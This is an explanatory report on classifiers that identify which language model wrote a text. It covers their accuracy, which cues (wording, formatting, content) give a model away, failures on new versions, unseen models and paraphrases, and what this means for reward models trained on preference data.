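The 97.1% accuracy on the five chat models amounts to about 145 errors in 5,000 responses. For pairs of these models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% (ChatGPT and DeepSeek) to 99.9% (Gemini and DeepSeek), and it was at least 99.3% for every pair that included Claude.

Choosing among five models was hardly less accurate than choosing between the two most similar ones, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, because confusion between those two only affects their own responses and most other pairs caused few errors. If no more than one of the ten pairwise classifiers had misclassified any given response, their errors would add up to 4.1% in the five-way task. The five-way classifier's error rate was only 2.9%. Some responses were probably hard for several pairwise classifiers, and the five-way classifier also had more training data.

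The classifier's accuracy was 96.3% on the instruct group and 87.3% on the base group. Nearly all of the drop comes from confusing Llama with Qwen. The classifier told their instruct versions apart 97.8% of the time, but their base versions only 81.7% of the time. Every other base pair stayed above 95%, and every instruct pair that included Gemma reached 99.9%.

Training models to follow instructions thus seems to make Llama and Qwen more distinct. But the two groups also differed in their prompts and in how they picked tokens, and either difference could account for part of the gap. The instruct models always took the most probable token, which removes randomness, whereas the base models sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

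### Which encoder, and how much data

Sun and colleagues repeated the test with five encoders from different generations. ELMo is a recurrent network from 2018, which processes a text word by word. BERT, T5 and GPT-2 are early transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. LLM2vec, from 2024, converts a much larger language model into an encoder by letting each token's vector depend on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The table shows the accuracy on held-out responses for each group.

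| Models to tell apart | ELMo | BERT | T5 | GPT-2 | LLM2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat models | 90.8% | 91.1% | 90.5% | 92.1% | 97.1% |
| Four instruct models | 91.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Four base models | 69.8% | 66.0% | 67.9% | 80.2% | 87.3% |

On the chat models, every encoder did better than word counts, which reached 85.5%. The four older encoders scored within two percentage points of one another. LLM2vec made well under half as many errors as GPT-2, the best of those four.

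The encoders' scores differed more on the base models, where GPT-2 beat BERT by 14 points. This may be because OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to continue web text, which is what the base models were doing. GPT-2 is also the closest of the four to a typical reward model. Each of its token vectors depends only on the text up to that point, so Sun and colleagues attached the output layer to the last token's vector, the only one that reflects the whole response.

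The table can't show which property of LLM2vec explains its result. It is larger and newer than the others, learned from far more text, and was the only one that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA. They adjusted all the weights of the other four and tried eight learning rates for each. Ko and colleagues' experiments with ATLAS suggest that size alone matters little when the test texts resemble the training texts. With 10,000 texts per family, ATLAS reached 98.3% using a language model with half a billion parameters and 99.6% using one with seven billion.

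Sun and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more training responses, up to about 10,000, in all three of their model groups. They used the same number of updates in every run, so the classifier saw each response thousands of times in the smallest runs. With 10 training responses, it reached 40.3% on the instruct models. The paper compares this with a chance level of 20%, but the instruct group has four models, so chance is 25%. The result is therefore 1.6 times chance rather than twice, which is still clear evidence of a signal.

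Ko and colleagues report results for the middle of the range. Sun and colleagues' recipe scored 95.4% with 1,000 texts per family, 98.4% with 3,000 and 99.0% with 10,000. Tripling the data again added only half a point.

The training objective matters more when data are scarce. OTBDetector, one of the methods that pull vectors together and push them apart, reached only 48.6% with 1,000 texts per family. Training the same encoder with cross-entropy did not have this problem, and OTBDetector caught up at 10,000 texts per family. Reward models are trained on preference pairs with a similar logarithmic loss, and public preference datasets are large enough for a model to learn to identify the generators in them. UltraFeedback, for example, has about 15,000 responses per model on average.

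### How people compare

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, Sun and colleagues were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to choose between two models themselves. Guessing would give 50%, and their classifier scored at least 97.2% on every pair of chat models.

The comparison is rough, because Carnegie Mellon University does not report which two models or how many texts it used, and the classifier was trained on 10,000 responses from each model. The gap is still large. By the formula that links accuracy to the distance between two generators, an accuracy of 60% to 70% implies a distance of at least 0.2 to 0.4, while 97.2% implies at least 0.94. An annotator who compares two responses may therefore have little idea which models wrote them, even though a network trained on the annotator's labels could tell them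 apart almost every time.

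## Which features of the text give the model away

To find out which features of a response identify the model that wrote it, Sun and colleagues removed one kind of information from all the responses and trained a new classifier on what remained. For the five chat models, they first deleted punctuation, markdown symbols and extra white space. A classifier trained and tested on the stripped responses reached 95.1% accuracy, compared with 97.1% on the originals, so the words alone are enough to identify the model almost as accurately.

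Because the classifier is retrained on the altered text, its accuracy reflects how much information about the generator is left in that text. It doesn't measure how well a classifier trained on the original responses would cope with the alteration. That classifier may have learned to rely on bold headings, and it could do badly once they are gone even if the words contain just as much evidence. A retrained classifier can learn to use the words instead.

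Altering a text can't add information about its generator. For two generators with distributions $p$ and $q$ and any alteration $T$ that treats both generators' texts alike,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(T(p),T(q)\big) \le \mathrm{TV}(p,q),$$

because an alteration can make different texts identical but gives no way to separate texts that were already the same. The best possible accuracy can therefore only fall or stay the same. The measured accuracy is again only a lower bound, because the encoder learned from ordinary text and may handle the altered text badly.

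The table gives the results for the three groups of models. In both shuffling tests, Sun and colleagues removed the special characters first.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four instruct models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| No special characters | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
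| Markdown elements only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Chance | 20% | 25% | 25% |

### Words

Shuffling the words of a response removes its sentences, argument and order of points, leaving only which words it uses and how often. The classifier still attributed 88.9% of shuffled responses from the chat models correctly, compared with about 95.1% of unshuffled ones. Word order therefore helps, but most of the evidence is in which words a model uses and how often, which is also why simple word counts did so well on the same models.

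Some of these are stock phrases. Those with the largest regression coefficients include "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to", "here" and "based on" for Claude. ChatGPT might open a recipe with "Certainly!", while Claude often began an answer about a supplied passage with "According to the text". Among the smaller open models, Gemma's list contains "let me" and "know if", evidently parts of "let me know if".

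A phrase identifies a model only in comparison with the other candidates. "Such as" is characteristic of ChatGPT among the chat models and of Llama among the instruct models. The lists of characteristic phrases reflect layout as well as wording. For example, Llama's list includes "explanation the", which comes from the heading "Explanation" followed by a sentence that starts with "The".

Models also differ in how often they use the most common words. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chat models, perhaps because it wrote more in fragments, which need few articles or conjunctions. In one example from the paper, when asked how to cope with loneliness, ChatGPT gave eleven points, each explained in one or two full sentences. Claude gave seven headings with short fragments under them, such as "Get enough sleep" and "Keep a journal".

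Models also tend to reuse the same words when they answer a prompt again. Sun and colleagues measured this with ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. Two responses to the same prompt scored 0.66 on average when they came from the same chat model and 0.50 when they came from different models.

### Letters

Shuffling all the letters destroys the words and lowers accuracy on the chat models to 39.1%. This is almost twice the 20% that guessing would give, so some information remains. Sun and colleagues, however, describe the result as approaching chance and conclude that letters contribute very little.

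The classifier may not be using the letters themselves to identify which model wrote a shuffled response, because the five models use each letter of the alphabet at nearly the same rate. It could be using length, which shuffling doesn't change and which alone did clearly better than chance in Huang and colleagues' tests. This is possible at least for short responses, which end before the classifier's limit of 512 tokens.

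Text length can also affect vocabulary statistics. Smith and colleagues report that 86% of the words in GPT-4's texts were unique, compared with 61% for the larger Llama 3 model. But they limited GPT-4 to 250 tokens per text and Llama to 512. Longer texts repeat more words, so the different limits may explain part of the gap.

### Formatting

To test formatting alone, Sun and colleagues kept six markdown elements (bold, italics, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks) and replaced all other text with "xxx". A classifier trained on the resulting text reached 73.1% accuracy on the chat models.

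The models differ in which formatting elements they use and how often. ChatGPT tended to put a title in a header and the key term of each numbered point in bold. Claude wrote many responses with no headers or bold text, and preferred plain lists. Gemini used italics more than the other chat models, and Gemma 2, also from Google, used them more than the other open models.

Besides formatting such as bold text, the outline shows how many points a response makes and whether they have sub-points, which depends on how much content the model included and how it organised it. The 73.1% should therefore be read as the accuracy from formatting and structure together.

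Base models rarely use markdown, and classifying their responses by outline gave only 38.5% accuracy, where chance is 25%. Yet removing special characters lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points for the base group, compared with two for the chat models. Markdown can't explain much of that drop. Base models continue web pages, and they may differ in punctuation and line breaks, which the deletion also removed.

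### The opening of a response

Sun and colleagues also varied how much of each response the classifier received, always starting from the beginning. With only the first token, its accuracy was around 50% for both the chat and the instruct models.

The reason is that trained assistants open their answers in a limited number of ways. For $N$ equally frequent generators, where generator $k$ begins a response with token $w$ with probability $p_k(w)$, the best possible accuracy from the first token is

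$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_w \max_k\, p_k(w).$$

Suppose each of five generators started 37.5% of its responses with a word the others never started with, and they all chose their other first words in the same way. The sum of each first word's highest probability under any generator would be $5 \times 0.375 + 0.625 = 2.5$, and dividing by the five generators gives an accuracy of 50%. The real models' first words aren't separated this cleanly, but the most frequent ones vary a lot between models. Base models overlap much more, and often begin with "the", "and" or "of".

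Accuracy rises as the classifier receives more tokens and levels off at around 256, or roughly 190 English words. Many of the cues later in a long response probably repeat earlier ones. Some responses are also shorter than 256 tokens.

Classifiers can still do better than chance without a response's opening. Modarres and colleagues gave a classifier short excerpts from the beginning, middle or end of responses by their eight newer models. They had paraphrased the text, removed formatting and punctuation, and cut the first and last 15 words, which removed most stock openings. With 50-word excerpts, accuracy was about 22% for the beginning or middle and about 27% for the end, compared with 12.5% by chance. The end also gave the highest accuracy with 100, 200 or 400 words, possibly because closing summaries and offers of further help are often longer than the 15 words removed.

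### Asking for short or plain answers

A researcher can also ask the models to write differently, instead of altering finished responses. Sun and colleagues added an instruction to every prompt for the four instruct models and trained new classifiers on the responses. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when they asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists, bold or other markdown.

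Neither length nor formatting is necessary for recognition, though both help. The length limit nearly doubled the error rate, and the formatting ban more than doubled it. These instructions also change more than the feature they target. Asked to replace Brie in a recipe, ChatGPT normally suggested five cheeses in a numbered list, but only two when told to use plain text. Llama, given the same plain-text instruction, still went through six cheeses one by one, starting each entry with the cheese's name and a colon. The ban removed the markdown symbols but not Llama's list structure, and it increased the difference in length between ChatGPT's and Llama's answers.

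These results suggest that a developer could not hide which models wrote the responses in preference data just by making the responses equally long or removing their formatting.

### Does wording or meaning matter more?

The rewriting tests are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each response, translate it into Chinese or summarise it in one paragraph, then trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text. For the chat models, accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation and 58.1% after summarising. (The table with these figures gives the original accuracy as 97.8% instead of 97.1%.) The results show that information about the generator remains after rewriting, but because the classifiers were trained on rewritten text, they don't show that a classifier trained on original responses would recognise a paraphrase.

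Sun and colleagues infer that the meaning of the words matters more for identifying a model than the exact choice of words. That would follow if paraphrasing preserved little besides the meaning, but their own example preserves a good deal more. The paraphrase of ChatGPT's answer about loneliness is about as long as the original and has the same eleven points in the same order, still numbered and with bold headings. It also keeps some of the exact wording, including the list "reading, painting, cooking, or playing a musical instrument". Formatting and structure, both of which the paraphrase preserved, gave 73.1% accuracy on their own.

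Modarres and colleagues tested this more directly by asking GPT-4o mini to paraphrase responses while keeping the same list organisation and about the same number of words. A classifier using only length, layout, punctuation and repetition was 52.4% accurate on the original responses and 48.1% accurate on the paraphrases, so paraphrasing left these cues almost intact. Removing formatting, capitals, punctuation and the first and last words instead lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 25.6%.

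The base models also fit this explanation. Their outputs contain little markdown to preserve, and paraphrasing lowered accuracy by almost 16 percentage points for them, compared with about six for the chat models and four for the instruct models. The base models differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

Translation into Chinese removes nearly every English word, but it can preserve the cues those words carried, so the 91.8% is weaker evidence for meaning than it seems. If GPT-4o mini usually translates "certainly" with the same Chinese word, that word can identify ChatGPT just as "certainly" did. A perfectly consistent one-to-one translation would leave the distance between two generators unchanged. The translation also keeps the layout and the order of the points.

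Summaries are better evidence that content matters. A one-paragraph summary removes the original layout, most of the length and much of the wording, and keeps mostly the topics and claims that the original emphasised. Accuracy was still 58.1%, nearly three times chance. But a summary can reuse distinctive words, and a longer original may lead to a longer summary. The large drop in accuracy can't be attributed to wording alone, since the summary also leaves out most of the detail.

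To describe the differences in meaning, Sun and colleagues gave a language model 35 pairs of responses and asked it to summarize how the two writers differed. It described ChatGPT as giving detailed, in-depth explanations and Claude as more concise and direct. Other language models gave similar descriptions. These descriptions are plausible, but they can't separate meaning from style, because the models could see tone, word choice, opening lines and markdown as well as content, and the prompt asked about all of them.

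### Tests of content

Two newer experiments separate content from wording somewhat better. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) collected about 10,000 human short stories and had five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) write stories from matching prompts. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words.

Russell and colleagues then represented every story by its answers to 304 questions, such as how often the story jumps in time, how openly it states its themes, and whether the main character's choices bring about the ending. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for each story, and a gradient boosting classifier used the answers to predict which of six sources wrote it. The average F1 over the six sources was 0.77 with all 304 questions and 0.68 with only the 257 about narrative rather than style. Guessing would give about 0.17.

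This shows that the models' stories differ in what happens and how it is told. There are two reasons for caution. Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the writers, read the full prose before answering, so the wording may have influenced its answers about plot. The average also includes human authors, whose stories were much easier to separate from the rest than the models' stories were from one another. Differences in plot and storytelling have more room to appear in a long story than in a short answer to a factual question.

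Modarres and colleagues compared tasks that leave a model much freedom over content with tasks that leave it little. They trained on three sets of prompts and tested on a fourth, which had 40 prompts for each of five tasks. Accuracy was 95.3% for arguments and advice, 87.8% for creative writing and 84.7% for explanations. It was only 35.9% when the models had to rewrite a given passage and 39.4% when they had to combine four given notes into one text.

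The drop suggests that a model's choice of what to include is an important cue. A rewriting task still leaves some choice of words, so the drop would probably be smaller if models differed mainly in phrasing. But the drop may also have occurred because the given passage supplies words as well as content, and a model will probably reuse many of them, or because the training prompts contained few rewriting tasks.

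Accuracy varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The classifier correctly identified all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts based on notes and 36 of Llama 4 Maverick's, but only six of GPT-4.1's. Claude's and Llama's writing habits may persist even on narrow tasks, or the classifier may have tended to name one of those two when no model was a clear match.

### Why the cues are redundant

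Sun and colleagues' results don't show whether wording or meaning is the stronger cue. Classifiers reached 88.9% accuracy on shuffled words, which have no sentences or layout, and 91.4% on paraphrases, which change the wording but keep the layout and points. Each kind of text lacks something the other keeps, yet either is enough to recognise most responses. Several cues therefore identify the model independently, and a classifier can do without any one of them.

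When cues are redundant, the accuracy lost by removing one is a poor measure of how strong it was. Suppose generators A and B differ in three independent yes/no features, each present in 90% of A's texts and 10% of B's. A majority vote of the three is right 97.2% of the time. Removing one feature lowers the best accuracy to 90%, and removing a second lowers it no further, even though any of the three alone would give 90%.

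How important formatting seems depends on the test. A classifier given only markdown formatting and structure improves from 20% to 73.1% accuracy, so someone who ran only that test could conclude that the classifier relies mostly on formatting. But removing formatting together with all punctuation lowers accuracy by two percentage points, which on its own could suggest that formatting hardly matters.

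Modarres and colleagues removed several kinds of cue at once and measured the accuracy of the classifier that used all their features. Fully paraphrasing the responses lowered its accuracy from 81.4% to 71.9%. Stripping formatting, punctuation, capitals and the first and last words from the original responses instead lowered it to 67.0%. Doing both lowered it to 55.9%, which is still more than four times chance.

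Paraphrasing and stripping seem to have removed largely different information. Doing both lowered accuracy by 25.5 points, close to the 23.9 points that the separate losses add up to. If the two had mostly removed cues that could replace each other, the combined loss should have been much larger than that sum. The text left after both alterations must still contain other cues, such as content and the words that the paraphrase kept. Percentage points of accuracy are a rough scale for this comparison, because a point is harder to gain near 100% than in the middle of the range.

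A reward model can recognise the same generator from any of several redundant features. If the labels in a preference dataset depend on which language model wrote the response, the reward model can learn to score responses by their headers, stock phrases, sentence length or choice of points, whichever is easiest to learn. Removing one of these features from the data still leaves the others for the reward model to use.

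### Newer models

The phrases Sun and colleagues list come from 2024 models, and some may already be useless for identifying current ones. Developers also try to remove habits that users complain about. Russell and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes. They expect choices about plot and character to last longer than such surface habits, because changing those choices would take more than light editing.

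A more recent list of habits describes how models write stories. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories, events escalate unusually little. GPT-5.4 often uses gossip to move the plot forward, and Gemini 3 Flash tends to describe characters from the outside. These are tendencies across thousands of stories, so gossip in a single story is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 wrote it.

Outside fiction, good descriptions of how the newest models write are scarce. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research and public comments up to 1 October 2026. It defines a verbal tic as an expression that recurs even when the situation hardly calls for it, such as routine praise for the user's question, formulaic contrasts and closing offers to continue. Some users still complain about such habits, while others report clearer prose. Wu and colleagues found few measurements that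 compare the latest releases under the same conditions.

A list of phrases can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi replaced the model behind that name with a version that repeats itself less. Anyone who collects responses to train a classifier therefore needs to record the date as well as the model's name.

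## When attribution becomes unreliable

Near-perfect accuracies come from tests in which the same model versions wrote the training and test responses, the prompts were of the same kinds, and nobody edited the responses afterwards. Accuracy usually stays high when only the prompts change. It falls a lot when the candidate models are closely related, when a developer updates a model, or when the text comes from a model that was not in the classifier's training data.

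### New prompts

Sun and colleagues trained four classifiers to tell the same four instruct models apart. They trained each classifier on responses to a different collection of prompts, then tested it on responses to all four collections. UltraChat consists mainly of synthetic dialogues, and Cosmopedia contains prompts for generating synthetic training texts. LmsysChat and WildChat record what real users asked chatbots. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

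| Test prompts | Trained on UltraChat | Trained on Cosmopedia | Trained on LmsysChat | Trained on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | 98.9% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| UltraChat | 96.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| WildChat | 92.4% | 94.9% | 92.0% | 95.7% |
| LmsysChat | 89.9% | 88.3% | 91.8% | 90.2% |

Training a classifier on one collection and testing it on another lowered accuracy by at most 3.7 percentage points. The choice of test prompts mattered more. All four classifiers, including the one trained on LmsysChat, did best on Cosmopedia and worst on LmsysChat. The real users in LmsysChat probably ask many questions with short answers, which contain less evidence of a model's style.

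Ko and colleagues tested Sun and colleagues' method on patent abstracts and forum questions, which were absent from the training data. They also replaced the standard instructions with a role, such as "a patent specialist". Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 95.0%, which is still high, but the error rate rose more than tenfold.

McGovern and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether a classifier could separate human from machine text on new subjects. In one collection, they found no statistically significant drop. In another, which pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, the average F1 fell from 0.985 to 0.818 when they left the test subject out of the training data. The score stayed at 0.941 for medicine but fell to 0.751 for finance. They suggest that training on more than the 5,000 samples they used might help.

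Some prompts also make two models hard to distinguish for any classifier, because both give much the same answer. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, measure this for individual prompts. They sample five responses from each of two models, A and B, and compute

$$\delta_{A,B} = \max(S_{AA}, S_{BB}) - S_{AB},$$

where $S_{AA}$ and $S_{BB}$ are the average similarities between responses from the same model and $S_{AB}$ is the average similarity between responses from different models. They call $\delta$ the separability. If A's responses have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, B's have 0.6, and the similarity across models is 0.5, the separability is 0.3. It is close to zero if both models nearly always give the same answer. It is also close to zero if each model's responses vary so much that two responses from one model are no more alike than two from different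 models.

Separability was lower for summaries of news articles than for summaries of dialogues, and lower for translations from German than from Czech. GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5-XXL, which were trained very differently, were easier to separate from each other than Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B were. The separability scores measure similarity in wording or meaning, so a trained classifier might still find a small, regular difference that they don't capture.

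### Models from one family

Models from the same family usually share much of their training data and procedure. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Their classifier identified the right size for 59.8% of responses, compared with 25% by chance. In tests with only two sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1% for 14B and 32B to 85.5% for 14B and 72B.

The difference in size doesn't fully explain these results. The classifier told the 7B and 14B models apart 77.0% of the time, but the 14B and 32B models only 63.1% of the time, even though the first pair differs in size by a factor of two and the second by slightly more. It told the 72B model apart from each of the other three at least 83.4% of the time.

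Modarres and colleagues also tested three models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model, called the student, to imitate another, called the teacher. Using all their features, they distinguished a 4B student from its Llama 8B teacher with 74.6% accuracy, and a 2B Gemma student from its 27B teacher with 77.9%. For an 8B student of a 12B Mistral model, however, accuracy was 99.6%. Length, layout, punctuation and repetition alone gave 99.3% on that pair, so the two models' responses must have differed clearly in form. Models with a shared origin are therefore likely, but not certain, to be confused with each other.

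Attribution is hardest when the responses come from one model with different sampling settings. Sun and colleagues generated responses from Llama 3.1 8B with four decoding methods. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Softmax sampling can pick any token, in proportion to its probability. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling allows only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability.

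When a classifier had to tell apart two decoding methods used with the same model, its accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, where chance was 50%. The three random methods were almost impossible to tell apart, at 50.0% to 52.1%. Greedy decoding was slightly easier to recognise, perhaps because it never picks an unlikely word. All four methods draw on the same probabilities, so they mostly produce the same phrases, formatting and choice of points. In preference data where one model writes both responses, different temperatures therefore give a classifier very little to distinguish them by.

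### Habits passed on through training data

A model can acquire another model's habits by training on its responses. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this with the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They fine-tuned both on the same ChatGPT dialogues from UltraChat, then trained a classifier to tell the two resulting models apart. Accuracy was only 59.8%, compared with 96.5% before. (The paper's main results give slightly higher starting points for this pair, 98.3% for the base versions and 99.9% for the instruct versions, so it's unclear which comparison the 96.5% comes from. The drop is very large in any case.)

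In the reverse experiment, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen2.5 7B base model once on responses from Llama and once on responses from Gemma. A classifier told the two versions apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, the fine-tuning responses influenced a model's recognisable style much more than the base model did. The effect may be weaker for commercial models, which go through several further stages of training.

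Ko and colleagues found the same inheritance in publicly available models. They took six student models whose developers had disclosed their teachers, and compared their texts with those of three candidate families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. For every student, most texts were attributed to the true teacher's family, with shares from 63.3% to 93.6%. This included two students of GPT built on different base models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

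The method also attributed most texts from four models to Claude or GPT, although the models' makers had not reported training them on another model's responses. It assigned Claude 93.8% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, 85.2% of those from Kimi-K2.6 and 84.7% of those from GLM 5.2. It assigned GPT 90.6% of the texts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This doesn't prove that the developers trained on Claude's or GPT's responses. The method could choose from only three model families, and models can become similar in other ways, for instance by learning from web pages that contain a lot of chatbot text.

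The comparison is informative because the method could also find that none of the three families explained a text better than an unadapted language model. This happened for at most 0.4% of the texts from the recent models, but for 68.2% from Falcon3 7B and 74.6% from Granite 3.0 8B, two models with no reported link to the three families. Whatever the cause of the resemblance, a text that a classifier attributes to Claude may come from another company's model if that model is missing from the list of candidates.

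### New versions

Developers release new versions of their models every few months, and a classifier trained on an older version may not recognise them. Ko and colleagues trained a classifier on one version from each of five model families and tested it on three later versions from each. The classifier only had to name the right family. For GPT, they trained on GPT-5 and tested on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For Claude, they trained on Opus 4.6 and tested on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

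With Sun and colleagues' recipe, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 72.0% on new versions of the models, even though the prompts were of the same kinds as in training. New kinds of text alone lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. When both changed, accuracy was 65.3%. The most direct remedy is to collect responses from each new version and retrain, but this requires knowing that the model has changed.

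Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, coped better, with 84.3% on new versions and 74.3% when the kinds of text also changed. When it compares how well each family's adapted language model predicts the text, it limits how much any single token can count. In its simplest form, the score of family $k$ for token $t$ is

$$r_{k,t} = \prod_{j \ne k} \min\left(\frac{p_k(t)}{p_j(t)},\, 1\right),$$

where $p_k(t)$ is the probability that the model adapted to family $k$ gives to the token after the preceding text. The score is 1 if no other family makes the token more probable, and it falls towards 0 as other families explain the token better. ATLAS averages these scores over the text and names the family with the highest average.

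Suppose a 100-token text could come from either of two model families. Family A gives 99 of the tokens 1.05 times the probability that family B does, but B gives the remaining token 1,000 times the probability that A does. Multiplying the token probabilities favours B, because 1.05 to the power of 99 is only about 125. With the limit, A averages 0.99 and B 0.95, so ATLAS attributes the text to A. A phrase that a new version has just started or stopped using is therefore less likely to decide the result. In a comparison of the two scoring methods, the limit raised accuracy on new versions from 78.2% to 82.8%.

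A better method seems to help more than additional training data from the old versions. ATLAS reached 80.1% on new versions after training on 1,000 texts per family, while DA-MTL, one of the fine-tuned encoders, reached only 72.8% with all of the nearly 30,000. Ko and colleagues designed both ATLAS and the benchmark, so these gains need an independent test.

### Models missing from the training data

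A closed-set classifier must choose one of its candidates, and it can do so with high confidence even when the text resembles none of them. In the earlier two-model example, "certainly" had a coefficient of 1.2 in favour of generator A. If a third model writes "certainly" three times and uses no other word that affects the score, the classifier gives A a probability of 97%. This only means that the text matches A much better than B.

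Sun and colleagues used this property to measure how similar models are. They took their five chat models and Microsoft's Phi-4, left out each model in turn, trained a classifier on the other five, and recorded how it labelled the missing model's responses. It labelled 82.8% of Grok's responses as ChatGPT's, along with most of Claude's and Gemini's. It labelled 55.9% of ChatGPT's responses and 76.0% of DeepSeek's as Phi-4's. Phi-4's developers used a lot of synthetic data, which may explain some of the resemblance.

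Detectors of machine text also do worse on unfamiliar models. McGovern and colleagues trained classifiers to separate human text from one model's text and measured the share of machine texts each classifier caught. That share fell by 0.01 on average when they changed the subjects but stayed within the same model family, and by 0.62 when they kept the subjects but switched to a different family. Despite the exception for ChatGPT's answers on finance and similar subjects, these results agree with Ko and colleagues' finding that a change of model reduces performance more than a change of subject.

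Open-set attribution tries to handle text from unknown models by allowing the classifier to name none of the known ones. Usually, the classifier attributes a text to an unknown model if its confidence in the best candidate falls below a threshold. A higher threshold rejects more texts by unknown models, but also more texts by known ones.

In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on books averaging 49,000 words by ten recent models. They left out one model at a time and set each method's threshold on separate books. With at least ten training books per model, a classifier that counts n-grams reached an F1 of 0.96 on known models and 0.92 on genres that were new for a model. On unseen models, where the right answer was to name no model, it scored 0.28. That figure is rough because the score varied widely between random splits of the data, but three neural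 classifiers also scored below 0.5.

Shetty and colleagues' method, TRACE, uses GPT-2 to calculate how uncertain the next token is at each point in a book. It then maps how this uncertainty changes from one token to the next and finds the known book with the most similar map. One version of TRACE scored 0.58 on unseen models, the best result in the test, but it was less accurate than counting n-grams on known models (0.91) and on new genres (0.82). The same version rejected books by unseen human authors perfectly. Unseen language models are much harder to reject, evidently because they write more like the known ones.

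### Edited, mixed and short texts

Retraining a classifier to handle paraphrased text, as Sun and colleagues did, requires knowing in advance how the text will be changed. McGovern and colleagues tested the harder case of a classifier trained on original texts. After DIPPER, a language model built for paraphrasing, rewrote the machine texts, the F1 of their n-gram classifier fell from 0.992 to 0.761. If human and machine texts were equally common, a program that always answered "machine" would score 0.667, so the classifier had lost much of its advantage over that baseline. With BERT features, F1 after paraphrasing was somewhat higher, at 0.811 or 0.848 depending on the classifier.

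This test compared human with machine text, so it doesn't show how far accuracy would fall for a classifier that chooses between models. Text paraphrased by a language model is still machine text, but it may have stylistic traits of both the paraphrasing model and the original one. That could make the original model harder to identify than the fact that a machine was involved.

People often rewrite some of a model's sentences and keep others, or combine passages from several models. A classifier that must name a single author can't label such a text correctly. Modarres and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by having a language model paraphrase about a third of the sentences in each response. Accuracy with all their features fell from 81.4% to 77.9%. But every response still had one main writer, and the classifier didn't have to identify who wrote each sentence. Ko and colleagues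 leave that harder problem to future work, and Shetty and colleagues limited their test to books with a single author.

The length of text needed for attribution depends on the task. Ko and colleagues got near-perfect scores on known models with texts of 90 to 220 words. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) tests shorter passages, but only to distinguish human text from that of one known model. The method needed at most 75 tokens to come within two percentage points of its performance at 150 tokens, though that performance may still be too low for a particular use. News and stories tended to need fewer tokens than factual passages, where human and machine text are often very similar. Rejecting unknown models may require far more text, since TRACE has not yet been adapted to texts under 10,000 tokens.

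### Rare targets

In the earlier example with 22 models, most of an accurate detector's positive answers were wrong. The reliability of a positive answer depends on how common the target model's texts are, which is called the base rate. Sensitivity is the share of the target model's texts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of other texts that it correctly leaves alone. By Bayes' rule,

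$$\frac{P(\text{target} \mid \text{flagged})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{flagged})} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}} \times \frac{P(\text{target})}{P(\text{other})}.$$

If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, a positive answer multiplies the odds that the target wrote the text by 0.95 divided by 0.05, or 19. In a balanced test, the target wrote half of the texts, so the odds after a positive answer are 19 to 1, and 95% of positive answers are right. If the target wrote one response in 22, the odds are 19 to 21, and only about 48% of positive answers are right. If it wrote one in 1,000, fewer than 2% are right.

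For 95% of positive answers to be right when the target wrote one response in 22, the detector could flag no more than about 0.24% of the other models' texts, instead of 5%. Testing several responses known to share a writer would also help. If the detector flags two of them and its errors are independent, the odds that the target wrote them are 361 to 21, so the answer is right about 94% of the time. But its errors probably aren't independent, because a model that writes like the target will be flagged repeatedly, as Grok would be by a classifier trained on ChatGPT but not on Grok.

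### Conditions inside a preference dataset

Few of these difficulties apply to a reward model in training. A preference dataset has a limited number of generators, and the people who built it usually know which model wrote each response. They normally store the responses as the models produced them, without paraphrasing. The reward model trains on these same responses, so during training it needs no rule for unknown models or later versions. In fixed-pair data, each generator also wrote exactly half of the responses, which is the most favourable base rate.

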